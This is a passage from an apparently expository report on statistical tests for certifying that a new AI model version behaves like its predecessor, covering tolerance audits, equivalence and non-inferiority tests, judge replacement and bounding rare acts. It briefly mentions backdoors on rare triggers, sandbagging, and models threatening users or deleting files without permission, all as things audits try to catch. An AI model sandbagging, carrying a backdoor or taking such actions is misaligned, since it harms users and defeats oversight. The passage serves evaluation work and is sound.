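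| ε | Yardstick | Version under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 8B with different sampling settings | Five copies of Llama 3 8B trained on unrelated tasks | All five flagged in every run |
| 0.076 | A version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse less | The same five copies | Alarms die out towards this value |
| 0.0072 | Llama 3 8B with worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), scored on translation | Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model | Flagged in nearly all runs after 100 prompts |
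| 0.0604 | Llama 3 70B with few-shot prompting, scored on translation | Aya-23-35B | No alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts |

The five copies had trained on tasks such as mathematics, translation and turning code into text, and all had become more toxic. When the auditors raised ε from 0.0038 to 0.076, the detection rate for each copy fell as ε approached that copy's estimated distance from the original, which is how a tolerance should work. However, at two values of ε, the test flagged one copy in 3 of 24 runs even though its estimated distance was within the tolerance. A test with a true error rate of 5% would give at least 3 false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this may be chance, or the estimated distance may have been too low.

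The choice of yardstick matters a great deal. The model trained to refuse less was supposed to represent a drastic change, but one of the five ordinary copies was more toxic and differed more from the original. In the translation experiments, the same yardstick, few-shot prompting, gave a tolerance eight times as large for the bigger model as for the smaller one. Few-shot prompting raised the bigger model's average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, more than 50% above the Llama model it was compared with, but the audit did not find that the distance exceeded the tolerance. The distance may have been within the tolerance, or 600 prompts may have been too few to show that it was not, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

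An ε of 0.0038 also doesn't correspond to any particular number of points of toxicity. For two of the corrupted copies, the estimated distance kept rising as the network was trained on more data, until the dataset ran out. Richter and colleagues averaged two estimates, one from a network trained on a single batch and one from a network trained on almost the full sample. Their values of ε therefore depend on the network, the batch size and the maximum number of prompts, so another auditor can't simply copy them.

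Richter and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the method. It is not designed to find a highly isolated change, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only on a rare trigger. It needs a scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for deception or for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. It can monitor several behaviours at once, but only under one overall tolerance. To set a separate tolerance for each behaviour, they suggest running parallel tests with a stricter error rate.

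### Why silence is not a certificate

Given enough prompts and a network that learns well enough, the audit will eventually detect any change larger than ε, which makes it a *test of power one*. Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, explains why such tests never accept their null hypothesis. The analyst stops either because the evidence of a change is strong enough or because the money has run out. Treating the second case as a finding of "no change" gives up the guarantee of detection, which holds only if the analyst is willing to wait indefinitely. Shim's own test, meant for online experiments comparing two versions of a product, has the same property. Its null hypothesis is that the average effect lies inside the margin, and it stops early only when it detects an effect outside the margin.

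For example, the audit detected the corrupted copies of Llama 3 in 80% of runs. In the other 20%, it used up to 2,000 prompts and did not flag a model that had lost its safety training.

A failure to detect a difference can be much weaker evidence than that. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether a provider is secretly answering some queries with a different model. In its hardest case, where the two sources of replies differed only in a sampling setting, a betting test limited to 200 queries detected the substitution in about 1% of 2,000 simulated runs. The paper classes a run without a detection as indeterminate, not as a pass. An auditor who publishes the detection rate for a change of a stated size at least lets readers judge how much weight to give a negative result. But a developer who used that rate to claim equivalence would be repeating the power approach that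 Schuirmann rejected.

### Certifying sameness while the data come in

The betting method can also support a claim of sameness if the auditor bets against a meaningful difference instead of against sameness. Koobs and Koning (2026) show how in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. Their TOST-E is a version of TOST built on *e-values*, which are measures of evidence that, like the wealth in the audit, average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

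The analyst keeps two accounts, each starting at 1. One holds the winnings from bets against the hypothesis that the new version is less warm by the margin or more, and the other holds the winnings from bets against the hypothesis that it is warmer by the margin or more. The analyst may claim equivalence as soon as both accounts hold at least 20. If the versions do differ by the margin or more, the bets in one account are fair at best, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The argument is the same as for ordinary TOST, except that it holds whenever the analyst decides to stop.

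In the simplest form, each bet compares how probable the data are if the true difference is zero with how probable they are if it equals the margin. With a warmth rate of 30% and a two-point margin, the analyst could claim equivalence after about 6,300 responses per version at the earliest. If the versions are identical, it takes about 10,400 on average. A fixed-sample TOST with 9,000 responses has 80% power, whereas the sequential test would have finished by then only about 54% of the time. But the sequential test lets the analyst keep collecting responses after an inconclusive result, which would inflate the error rate in ordinary TOST.

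These bets work poorly if the true difference is not close to zero. Once it exceeds half the margin, one of the accounts tends to shrink, and the analyst may never be able to claim equivalence, even if the true difference is within the margin. Koobs and Koning allow for this by spreading the bets over a range of possible differences. When the margin is the same on both sides, they also have a test based on the squared difference, which was more powerful than TOST-E in their simulations.

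A sequential equivalence test can also be inconclusive, because failing to reach the threshold of 20 doesn't show that the versions differ. An auditor who wants an answer either way can run it alongside a tolerance audit with the same margin. The equivalence test can certify that the difference is within the margin, and the tolerance audit can raise an alarm that it is larger. The auditor keeps sampling until one of these happens. If the true difference is exactly at the margin, the sampling will probably go on until the budget runs out.

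Zhou and colleagues pair two tests like this to answer a different question, whether a system has a weak spot. The "model's null" is that the system reaches a minimum average score on every sufficiently large group of inputs. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will, within a set budget, settle on a group where the system falls short of that score. Evidence against the model's null shows that the system has a weak spot, and evidence against the auditor's null shows that it has passed this particular audit, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. But a pass supports a general claim about the system only if the auditor's search method would eventually find a weak spot if there were one, and Zhou and colleagues warn against basing general claims on weak auditors.

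A running confidence interval can serve as both tests. *SLICE* (2026) considers an auditor estimating what share of queries a provider passes to a cheaper model. The auditor uses a *confidence sequence*, a confidence interval that stays valid however often it is checked. The auditor can certify the provider if the interval's upper end falls below the tolerated share, or raise an alarm if its lower end rises above that share.

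### When only one direction is harmful

TOST treats a rise and a fall in a trait as equally bad. For some traits that makes little sense. If a new version refuses plainly dangerous requests more often than the old one, nobody needs protection from the change. A *non-inferiority* test drops the harmless side. With higher scores meaning better behaviour, its hypotheses are

$$H_0: \delta \le -\Delta, \qquad H_1: \delta > -\Delta,$$

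so the developer has to show only that the new version is not worse by the margin or more. This is the lower of the two one-sided tests, used alone.

It needs less data, especially when the new version is an improvement. The following numbers are for a desirable trait that 30% of responses show, with a two-point margin and 80% power.

| True change | Non-inferiority test | TOST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,500 responses per version | 9,000 |
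| One point better | 2,900 | 26,000 |

TOST makes it harder to get an improved version through, because the improvement uses up half of the margin.

A non-inferiority test allows any amount of change in the direction that the developer has called harmless. For example, a version that refused every request would pass a test of whether it refuses dangerous ones. The developer should therefore test separately that the new version helps with harmless requests at least as often as the old one, to within a margin. For warmth, a two-sided test is safer, because a much warmer model may also flatter its users.

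Drug regulators treat the choice between the two claims as part of trial design. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers both and will replace two older documents, one on choosing the non-inferiority margin and one on switching between superiority and non-inferiority.

### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

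Bayesian analysts start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible differences, and update it with the data to get a *posterior*. They can then state how probable it is that the difference lies inside the margin, which neither TOST nor a tolerance audit can do. The psychologist John Kruschke turned this into a decision rule. The analyst sets a *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE, which is another name for the range from −Δ to Δ, and finds the interval that contains the most probable 95% of the posterior. The analyst accepts equivalence if the interval lies entirely inside the region, rejects it if the interval lies entirely outside, and otherwise draws no conclusion.

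Debian's *Equivalence test*, the manual page of a package for the statistical language R, sets this rule beside TOST and a third rule, *conditional equivalence testing*. Under the third rule, the analyst first runs an ordinary significance test and considers equivalence only if the result is not significant. The three can disagree on the same data. In the warmth example, with 30.0% against 30.5%, a two-point margin and a prior so spread out that it has almost no influence, the verdicts are:

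| Responses per version | TOST | Kruschke's rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 6,000 | Equivalent | Undecided | Equivalent |
| 100,000 | Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

The results in the middle row differ because, at 6,000 responses, the 90% interval used by TOST ends at 1.9 points, while the 95% interval used by Kruschke's rule ends at 2.1. In the last row, the conditional rule rules out equivalence because the half-point difference is significant, which brings back the error that equivalence testing was supposed to remove.

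Differences like the one in the middle row come more from the thresholds than from conflict between schools of statistics. The simulations in *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) suggest that analysts can calibrate Kruschke's rule, frequentist equivalence tests and Bayes factors to give almost identical results. A *Bayes factor* measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) links Bayes factors to Kruschke's rule by treating the region as a null hypothesis that covers an interval instead of a single point.

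All of this still requires a margin. The R package sets a default region from the properties of the data, but its manual warns that finding suitable limits takes some attention. A developer can't use the default to determine how much lost warmth would matter to users.

The prior can also shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. Suppose the analyst expects small changes and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. With only 500 responses per version, too few for TOST to show equivalence whatever the result, the 95% posterior interval runs from −1.8 to +1.9, and the versions count as equivalent under Kruschke's rule. But the prior alone puts 95% of its probability between −1.96 and +1.96, so the analyst would have reached the same verdict with no data. Readers of a Bayesian claim of sameness should therefore check what verdict the prior alone would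 give.

### Who should bear the burden?

For a developer, the answer depends on the stage of the work. During training, a team may want to check dozens of intermediate copies. A tolerance audit is sensible here because false alarms are rare and a later evaluation can still catch what the audit misses. Richter and colleagues propose their audit as a screening tool for deciding where a full evaluation is worth the money.

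A developer who announces that a new version behaves like the old one should have to prove it, because the developer is making the claim and can collect more responses if the first sample is inconclusive. This requirement will delay some harmless upgrades, since even with 9,000 responses per version, TOST fails to certify identical versions 20% of the time.

Treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing has changed risks missing a real change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a developer who releases some changes on evaluation scores alone and tests others on live users. Partway through, the relationship between scores and real outcomes breaks down. A sequential monitor on the results from live users detects the break in only 1.7% of runs, even though no useful rule for releasing on scores alone can still achieve the success rate it was designed to guarantee.

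A regulator may need both kinds of test. When approving an update, it can require the applicant to prove equivalence or non-inferiority, as drug regulators do. Some harmless updates will then fail, and the cost of large samples will be hardest on small developers. When a regulator accuses a provider of having changed a certified model, the regulator should have to prove the change, because a false accusation is a serious error. Many real changes will then go unpunished. The simple audit, for example, missed 71% of three-point changes.

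A regulator that monitors many models has to be even stricter, because betting makes repeated checks safe only for a single model. Among 200 unchanged models, a 5% error rate allows ten false alarms on average. Cutting the rate to 0.1% requires the wealth to reach 1,000 instead of 20, which takes about 2.3 times as many prompts if the wealth grows at a steady rate.

Users are in the weakest position. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, notes that the provider controls both the model and the information about it, so an outside auditor cannot tell when a change makes an earlier audit out of date. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can still run its own tolerance audit, and it may want a looser error rate than a regulator would. If a false alarm takes only an afternoon to check, the company could accept a 20% error rate and stop when the wealth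 reaches 5. This takes about half as many prompts as a 5% rate, so the company would find real changes sooner, though it would also investigate more false alarms.

A company that can't risk an unnoticed change, such as one that gives medical advice, should ask for proof that a new version behaves like the old one before it switches. It can gather that proof only while the old version is still available. If the provider gives 30 days' notice and the company can collect 100 responses a day from each version, it will have 3,000 of each. With a two-point margin and a trait that 30% of responses show, two identical versions would pass TOST only about 4% of the time.

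## What must match: averages, single answers, distributions and rare acts

Most of the calculations so far compare two averages, but users may care about something else. Suppose one version replies warmly to half the prompts on a list and briskly to the rest, and its replacement does the reverse. Both reply warmly half the time. With enough prompts, they would pass an equivalence test of average warmth at any margin, yet everyone who sends one of those prompts would get a different kind of reply from the replacement.

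Two versions can match on one quantity and differ on another, so a developer has to choose which quantity to compare before choosing a margin. It might be the average score, the answers to particular prompts, the whole distribution of scores, or the rate of an act too rare to affect the average.

### Equal scores, different answers

Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals show how much an average can hide. The median net difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median disagreement rate was 12.0%, more than five times as large. (Within single comparisons, the median ratio was about four.)

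In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they still disagreed on some items. The most extreme case was a copy of a small 2023 model, tested on 198 questions about school geography. Each model got 34 questions right that the other got wrong, so both scored 42.9%. A significance test correctly gave p = 1.0 because neither model was better, but a third of the results had changed. That case is unusual, since the median disagreement rate among the 145 was 7.2%. Short tests also make exact ties more likely.

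The ratio of five also depends on the length of the tests. Adding questions shrinks the part of the net difference that comes from luck but doesn't systematically change the disagreement rate. With 200 questions and 12% disagreement, two equally accurate models would show a median net difference of 1.7 points by luck alone. Much of the 2.2-point net difference may therefore be noise, and longer tests would probably show a higher ratio. Better compression lowers both the disagreement rate and the net difference. In the 309 comparisons using one vendor's copies of Llama 3.1, the median disagreement rate was 4.8% and the median net difference was 0.9 points.

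Whether the hidden changes matter depends on the use. For someone who wants to know how many exam questions a model can answer, 34 gains and 34 losses cancel out. But suppose a company has checked the model's replies to its customers' 500 most common questions. If the versions disagree on 12% of them, split evenly between gains and losses, about 30 replies will go from right to wrong, and the company won't know which.

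The losses can also fall mainly on one group of users. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts a method that clinicians use to judge whether an individual patient has really improved, and applies it to single test items. Llama 3.1 had a higher overall score than Llama 3 and did better in three subject areas, but it did worse in physics. Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 in three areas but worse in law.

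### Telling a changed answer from a random one

Counting disagreements works well when each version always gives the same answer to the same question. This is true of most of Singh's comparisons, which use multiple-choice tests where the software compares the probabilities of the listed answers, without random sampling. A model that samples its replies can answer the same question differently, so even identical versions can disagree, as they did on 42% of prompts in the earlier example.

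*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a way to separate real changes from this noise when a provider replaces a commercial model. The analyst sends every item several times to each version, and counts an item as changed only if the difference is both statistically significant and larger than a set minimum. To estimate how many items would seem to have changed if the versions were identical, the analyst pools each item's results from both versions, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the classification, doing this a thousand times. The analyst concludes that there is real change only if the actual share of changed items exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares from these random splits.

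This protects well against false reports of change, but like any significance test, it cannot support a claim that the answers are the same. It will also miss many real changes when there are few replies per prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in one prompt's rate of warm replies, the analyst needs about 93 replies to that prompt from each version.

A claim that two versions behave alike needs a measure of how much results on individual items changed, because rises and falls cancel in the average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports both the net change, which is this average, and *item instability*, the average size of the changes regardless of direction. In an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions, the median net change across 32 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.7 points, while the median instability was 6.8 points.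 These changes came from the added text, so they don't show how much results would change with a new version, but rises and falls cancel in the same way when versions are compared.

Instability is awkward to test against a margin because it uses absolute differences, so random noise doesn't cancel out. If two identical versions each gave ten replies per prompt, and each reply had a 30% chance of being warm, the measured instability would be about 16 points.

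A better choice is τ, the standard deviation of the true per-prompt differences, which appeared earlier as a source of sampling error. If $s^2$ is the variance of the observed per-prompt differences, $r$ the number of replies per prompt, and $\sigma_w^2$ the random variance of the difference between two single replies, the analyst can subtract the noise:

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = s^2 - \frac{\sigma_w^2}{r}.$$

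The developer can then set one margin for the average difference and another for τ, and claim sameness on τ only if its upper confidence limit is below its margin. An average difference of zero with a τ of 10 points would be a substantial change. If the per-prompt differences follow a normal distribution, about a third of the prompts have shifted by more than 10 points, and nearly one in twenty by more than 20.

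### When chance decides which model is better

Net differences are especially uninformative when the two models are very similar. In his experiment with repeated compressions, Singh used two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which store each weight in only four bits. He gave both methods the same five selections of calibration text and tested the four compressed models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

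In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed with the calibration text. With Llama 3.1 8B on all 14,042 MMLU questions, AWQ led by 1.4 to 4.7 points for four of the five selections of calibration text, and GPTQ led by 1.8 points for the fifth. A team that compressed the model once with each method could easily have chosen the wrong one. Averaging over the five selections made the ranking more stable. In six of the eight combinations, fewer than 5% of random resamples reversed it, but five selections are too few to establish how stable such averages are in general.

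The disagreement rate in this experiment was typically 12.7 times the net difference. The ratio was highest for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where GPTQ averaged 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%, a net difference of 0.6 points. GPTQ solved and AWQ failed 9.1% of all the problems, while AWQ solved and GPTQ failed 8.5%.

Singh calculates that an equivalence test with a two-point margin would need 2,730 problems at this disagreement rate. This figure is too low for the same reason as his 1,855 for the whole collection, and the test would need about 3,780.

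The correction strengthens his conclusion that the evaluation was too small. With his 1,000 problems, the 90% interval for a single pair of compressed copies would extend about 2.2 points on either side of the estimate, so it could not have fitted inside a two-point margin, whatever the result.

Singh also found that the scoring rule can change a score more than the compression does. On GSM8K, the same replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.2% under one rule for extracting the final answer and 56.6% under another. The stricter rule rejected answers written with a dollar sign. Both versions in a comparison therefore need the same scorer. For traits such as warmth, the scorer is often another language model, which its own provider will eventually replace.

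### Replacing a judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three such replacements. They asked an old and a new version of each judging model to score the same machine-learning research proposals, which came from conference submissions and so already had scores from human reviewers. They describe three ways in which the scores can change:

- **Origin:** the new judge is stricter or more lenient by about the same amount everywhere. The order of the proposals survives, and the user can correct the scores by recalibrating them.
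- **Order:** the new judge weighs the criteria differently, so some proposals change places. No formula based on the old scores can predict the new order, and the user has to rescore the proposals.
- **Resolution:** the new judge gives nearly everything the same score. Recalibration cannot restore the missing distinctions, so the user should not deploy the judge.

The table gives results for proposals outside the small set used to calibrate the judges. The last column shows how much of the change in the top 30% exceeds *within-version variation*, which here means the change when the same version scores the same proposals again.

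| Replacement | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over rescoring by the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Zhang and Yang class Qwen as mainly a change of origin, Gemma as a change of order and Mistral as a loss of resolution.

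Gemma is the clearest example of what a test of averages can miss. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These shifts largely cancel, so the average moved by only 0.11 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from about −0.01 to +0.23. With a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation, the test would count the two versions as equivalent.

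With Mistral, the average is misleading in another way. It shifted by 0.45 towards leniency, which doesn't show that 93% of the new judge's scores fell on a single value. Turnover in the top 30% was 59%, not far from the 70% expected if the second selection were random, but most of it was not due to the new version. Rescoring with the same version already changed about 45% of the selection, partly because the old Mistral judge was itself unreliable. The concentration on one value is therefore much stronger evidence than the turnover that the new judge is unusable for this task.

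The new Mistral version failed at turning its assessment of a proposal into a number. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, unlike its predecessor. A developer who compared the written comments might have concluded that nothing was wrong, or even that the judge had improved.

It also depended on the wording of the instructions. On a set of 48 test proposals, paraphrasing the instructions reduced the share of scores on the most common value from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the sampling settings. On 48 pieces of code, the new version gave higher scores than the old version but still distinguished good work from bad.

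To avoid such surprises, Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality before relying on it. The user checks first for a loss of resolution, then for a change of order, then for a shift in the average. Zhang and Yang settled their thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the three replacements are not an independent test of those thresholds. The thresholds gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models, but neither pair had a loss of resolution, so the most important check remains untested on new cases.

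### Matching the whole distribution

A developer who wants to catch a collapse like Mistral's can set a margin for the whole distribution of scores. Suppose a grader rates warmth from 1 to 10. For each cut-off, the analyst compares the shares of the two versions' replies that score at or below it, and notes the largest gap. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far all these shares can be from their true values at the same time. With 10,000 independent replies per version, the true largest gap exceeds the observed one by less than three percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. An observed gap of one percentage point would therefore support a claim of equivalence to within four percentage points at every cut-off.

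This covers changes that leave the average the same, such as when a version that is always moderately warm is replaced by one that alternates between gushing and cold. It does not cover the example at the start of this section, where the two versions reply warmly to different prompts but have identical distributions. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison, such as one that sets a margin on τ, would reveal that difference.

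Matching distributions is also a demanding standard, and sometimes the wrong one. If a new version of a judge scores every proposal one point higher than the old version did, the distributions differ a great deal, but a conference that takes the top 30% will choose the same proposals. That conference needs a margin on the share of selections that change. A single version can change its selections when it scores the proposals twice, so the change between versions should be compared with the change between two runs of the same version.

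### The prompts are part of the claim

Even after the developer has chosen which quantity to compare, its value depends on the prompts. For example, Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked twenty models to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Each model rated every paper from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept. The table compares the shares of papers that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, voted to accept.

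| Papers | Number | Fall in the share accepted, from Opus 4.6 to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027, main sample | 22 | 68 points |
| ICLR 2027, random sample | 183 | 52 points |
| ICLR 2027, second batch | 57 | 44 points |
| ICLR 2026, already decided | 21 | 14 points |

The difference between 68 and 14 points is at best a rough estimate, because both sets are small and Guo selected them differently, the first by the human reviewers' initial ratings and the second by the conference's final decisions. He also removed papers if either version's review contained a claim to recognise them. The random sample gives the best estimate for current submissions, with a 95% interval of 45 to 58 points. Still, a developer who had tested the two versions only on the older papers would have badly underestimated the change.

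Guo's other measurements suggest why the gap varies so much. He asked each version to estimate where a paper stood among all submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. Opus 4.6 voted to accept papers it placed above about 42, while Opus 5.5's cutoff was about 52. Opus 4.6 gave the median paper in the main sample 55, above its cutoff, but gave the median older paper only 35. If most papers fall below both cutoffs, both versions reject them, and their votes don't reveal even a large difference between the versions. Both versions rejected all ten older papers left after a stricter check for recognition, so the measured gap there was zero.

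The same thing can happen with any trait that the grader marks as present or absent. For example, a difference in readiness to refuse appears on borderline requests, where one version refuses and the other does not. A developer who leaves out these requests can report equivalence without testing the behaviour most likely to have changed.

Which version scores more leniently can also depend on whether the prompt includes the paper under review. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of the 22 papers and asked each version to rate the remaining critiques. Opus 5.5 accepted 17 points more than Opus 4.6 when given only the critiques, but 14 points fewer when also given the papers.

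Here too, the result depends on which quantity is compared. The two versions' estimates of where papers stood correlated at 0.73 in the second batch. Repeated runs of the same version on the main sample correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. If each version accepted the top 30% of papers by its own estimates, the two would give the same verdict on about 46 of 56 papers. Their direct ratings gave the same verdict on only 32. A change of version would therefore affect a conference that used the models to rank papers much less than one that used their votes.

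For an average, the dependence on prompts has a simple form. If a share $w_g$ of the prompts belongs to group $g$, and the versions differ by $\delta_g$ on that group, the overall difference is

$$\delta = \sum_g w_g\,\delta_g.$$

In the earlier example, one version is ten points warmer about bereavement and five points cooler about tax. If a third of the prompts concern bereavement and two thirds tax, the average difference is zero. If the proportions are reversed, it is five points. The developer could honestly report that the same two versions are equivalent on the first set of prompts and clearly different on the second.

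Developers who claim equivalence should therefore name the prompts the claim covers and explain how they chose them. For a particular product, the most useful set is a random sample of the prompts its users send, where privacy rules allow that. If the mix of prompts is likely to vary between customers or over time, the developer can instead require the difference to lie inside the margin in every group of prompts. By the formula, the difference then lies inside the margin for every mix of those groups, though it could still fall outside the margin in a group the developer didn't think of.

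### Acts too rare to affect the average

Some behaviour matters even if it almost never happens, such as threatening a user or deleting files without permission. An ordinary margin is too wide to catch an increase in such acts. If the old version threatens a user in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the new one does so in 1 of 100, the rate has risen a hundredfold, but the difference is less than one percentage point and would pass a test with a two-point margin.

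The natural first step is to run many trials and count. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a count of zero, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no events in 30,000 trials, the upper bound is about 1 in 10,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how much the model is used. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 such acts daily.

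If both versions have no events in 30,000 trials, it is tempting to call them equally safe. But the data are compatible with one version that never commits the act and another that does so nearly 1,000 times a day on that service. To claim that the new version is no worse, the developer has to bound the difference, as in a non-inferiority test. If both true rates are $p$ and the margin is $\Delta$, a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power needs

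$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

trials per version. (The second constant is 0.84 here, instead of the 1.28 used for TOST, because this test has only one side.) To rule out a rise of 1 in 10,000 when the old rate is also 1 in 10,000, this gives about 124,000 trials per version. Each version would commit the act only about 12 times, which makes the formula rough. A more careful one, which allows for the larger random variation if the new version really is worse, gives about 140,000.

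A rise of 1 in 10,000 from that base is a doubling. For rare acts, a ratio is often a more natural margin than a difference in percentage points, but it becomes very expensive as the base rate falls. By the simple formula:

| Rate of the act in both versions | Trials per version to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 124,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.24 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.4 million |

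A developer who already knows the old version's rate from long use can test the new version alone, but ruling out a doubling from 1 in 10,000 still takes about 100,000 trials. Requiring zero events in 15,000 trials would also rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000, but a new version with the same rate as the old one would pass only 22% of the time.

These figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 100 replies to each of 300 prompts, and the act always follows certain unusual requests and never occurs otherwise. The developer has then tested only 300 requests. If none of them triggers the act, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of requests do, a bound 100 times weaker than 1 in 10,000.

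The grader's mistakes also matter more when the act is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, perhaps ten times the number of real events. People can check the flagged replies, but they will not see the events the grader missed. If it misses one in five, the upper bound on the event rate after a count of zero rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000. If the new version words its bad replies in ways the grader recognises less often, it can look safer than the old one when it isn't.

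Developers usually reduce the number of trials needed by using prompts that provoke the act. If the old version commits it on 5% of such prompts, about 235 trials per version are enough to rule out a rise to 10%. These tests are well worth running because they can reveal a large change quickly and with few trials. But the prompts cover only provocations that the test writers already knew, and a new version may fail on others. The result therefore supports a claim only about those prompts. To extend it to ordinary use, the developer would need to know how often users send similar requests and how often the act follows requests the tests left out.

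## Margins taken from statistical spread

The two-point margin for warmth in the earlier examples was arbitrary. A developer who has thousands of trait scores, but no evidence of how much warmth matters to users, may try to get a margin from the scores themselves. Most ways of doing this have the form

$$\Delta = c \times s,$$

where $s$ measures how much the scores vary and $c$ is a multiplier. The method is cheap and works for any trait. But scores vary for several reasons at once, and the margin can change several times over depending on which variation the developer uses for $s$.

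### Small, medium and large effects

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. In his textbook *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), Cohen called a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A developer who sets $c$ at 0.2 treats anything less than a small effect as no effect. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* justifies its three-point margin partly in this way, since three points is about 0.2 standard deviations of its scores.

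For warmth, the result depends on what the standard deviation describes. If 30% of replies are warm, single replies scored 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}$, or 46 percentage points, so a small effect is about 9 points. Now suppose the analyst first averages the replies to each prompt, and the true rate of warmth varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. A small effect is then 2 points. With a limited number of replies per prompt, the averages also contain random noise, and the margin falls somewhere in between:

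| Replies per prompt | Standard deviation of prompt averages | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 9.2 points | 23 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 3.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 11 points | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Unlimited | 10 points | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

The versions and their users are the same in every row. The developer also has a financial reason to prefer the top row's 9.2-point margin, which needs only about 430 independent responses per version for 80% power, compared with 9,000 for a two-point margin.

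The choice of unit can also make a margin very strict or very loose. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports a d above 30 for one comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of three nearly identical run averages. The paper warns against reading this as a conventional effect size. A margin of 0.2 on that scale would be less than 1/150 of the observed difference. The translation study set its margins for 14 automatic metrics in raw points, and all 14 passed, including one with a d of 0.69, well above Cohen's "medium".

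For two proportions, Cohen proposed a different measure, *h*, with the same three labels:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

Starting from 30%, an h of 0.2 corresponds to a rise to 39.5% or a fall to 21.3%. For rare acts, the labels can hide important changes. A rise from 1% to 4% counts only as "small", and the hundredfold rise in threats from the previous section, from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 100, has an h of 0.18, which is below the threshold for "small". The arcsine formula makes equal values of h about equally easy to detect at any base rate, which is what a researcher needs when planning a sample size. But a change that is hard to detect may still be important.

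Cohen advised readers to use values from theory or experience in their own field instead of his labels where possible. Research on personality suggests why. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models play 100 invented people and fill in a 44-item questionnaire that scores five personality traits from 1 to 5. For comparison, they cited earlier research in which real people's traits typically changed by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations after a major life event, such as divorce or losing a job. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations, which Cohen labelled "small", would therefore treat a shift as large as those events typically produce as "no change". That might be acceptable in a chatbot, but the label isn't enough to decide whether it is.

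The margin also depends on which standard deviation is used. On the questionnaire's scale, the invented people's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7, while their changes after an event had a standard deviation of about 0.19. A multiplier of 0.2 gives a margin of about 0.14 using the first and 0.04 using the second.

### Half a standard deviation

Another rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, has more evidence behind it. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-Related Quality of Life*, reviewed 38 studies that estimated the smallest important change in patients' scores on health questionnaires. The estimates averaged 0.495 standard deviations, and most were close to that. Researchers have since used half a standard deviation as a general threshold for changes that matter.

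The review covered health questionnaires, and it gives no evidence that the same fraction applies to a grader's scores for a language model. If each reply is scored yes or no for warmth, the rule would allow the share of warm replies to fall from 30% to 7%.

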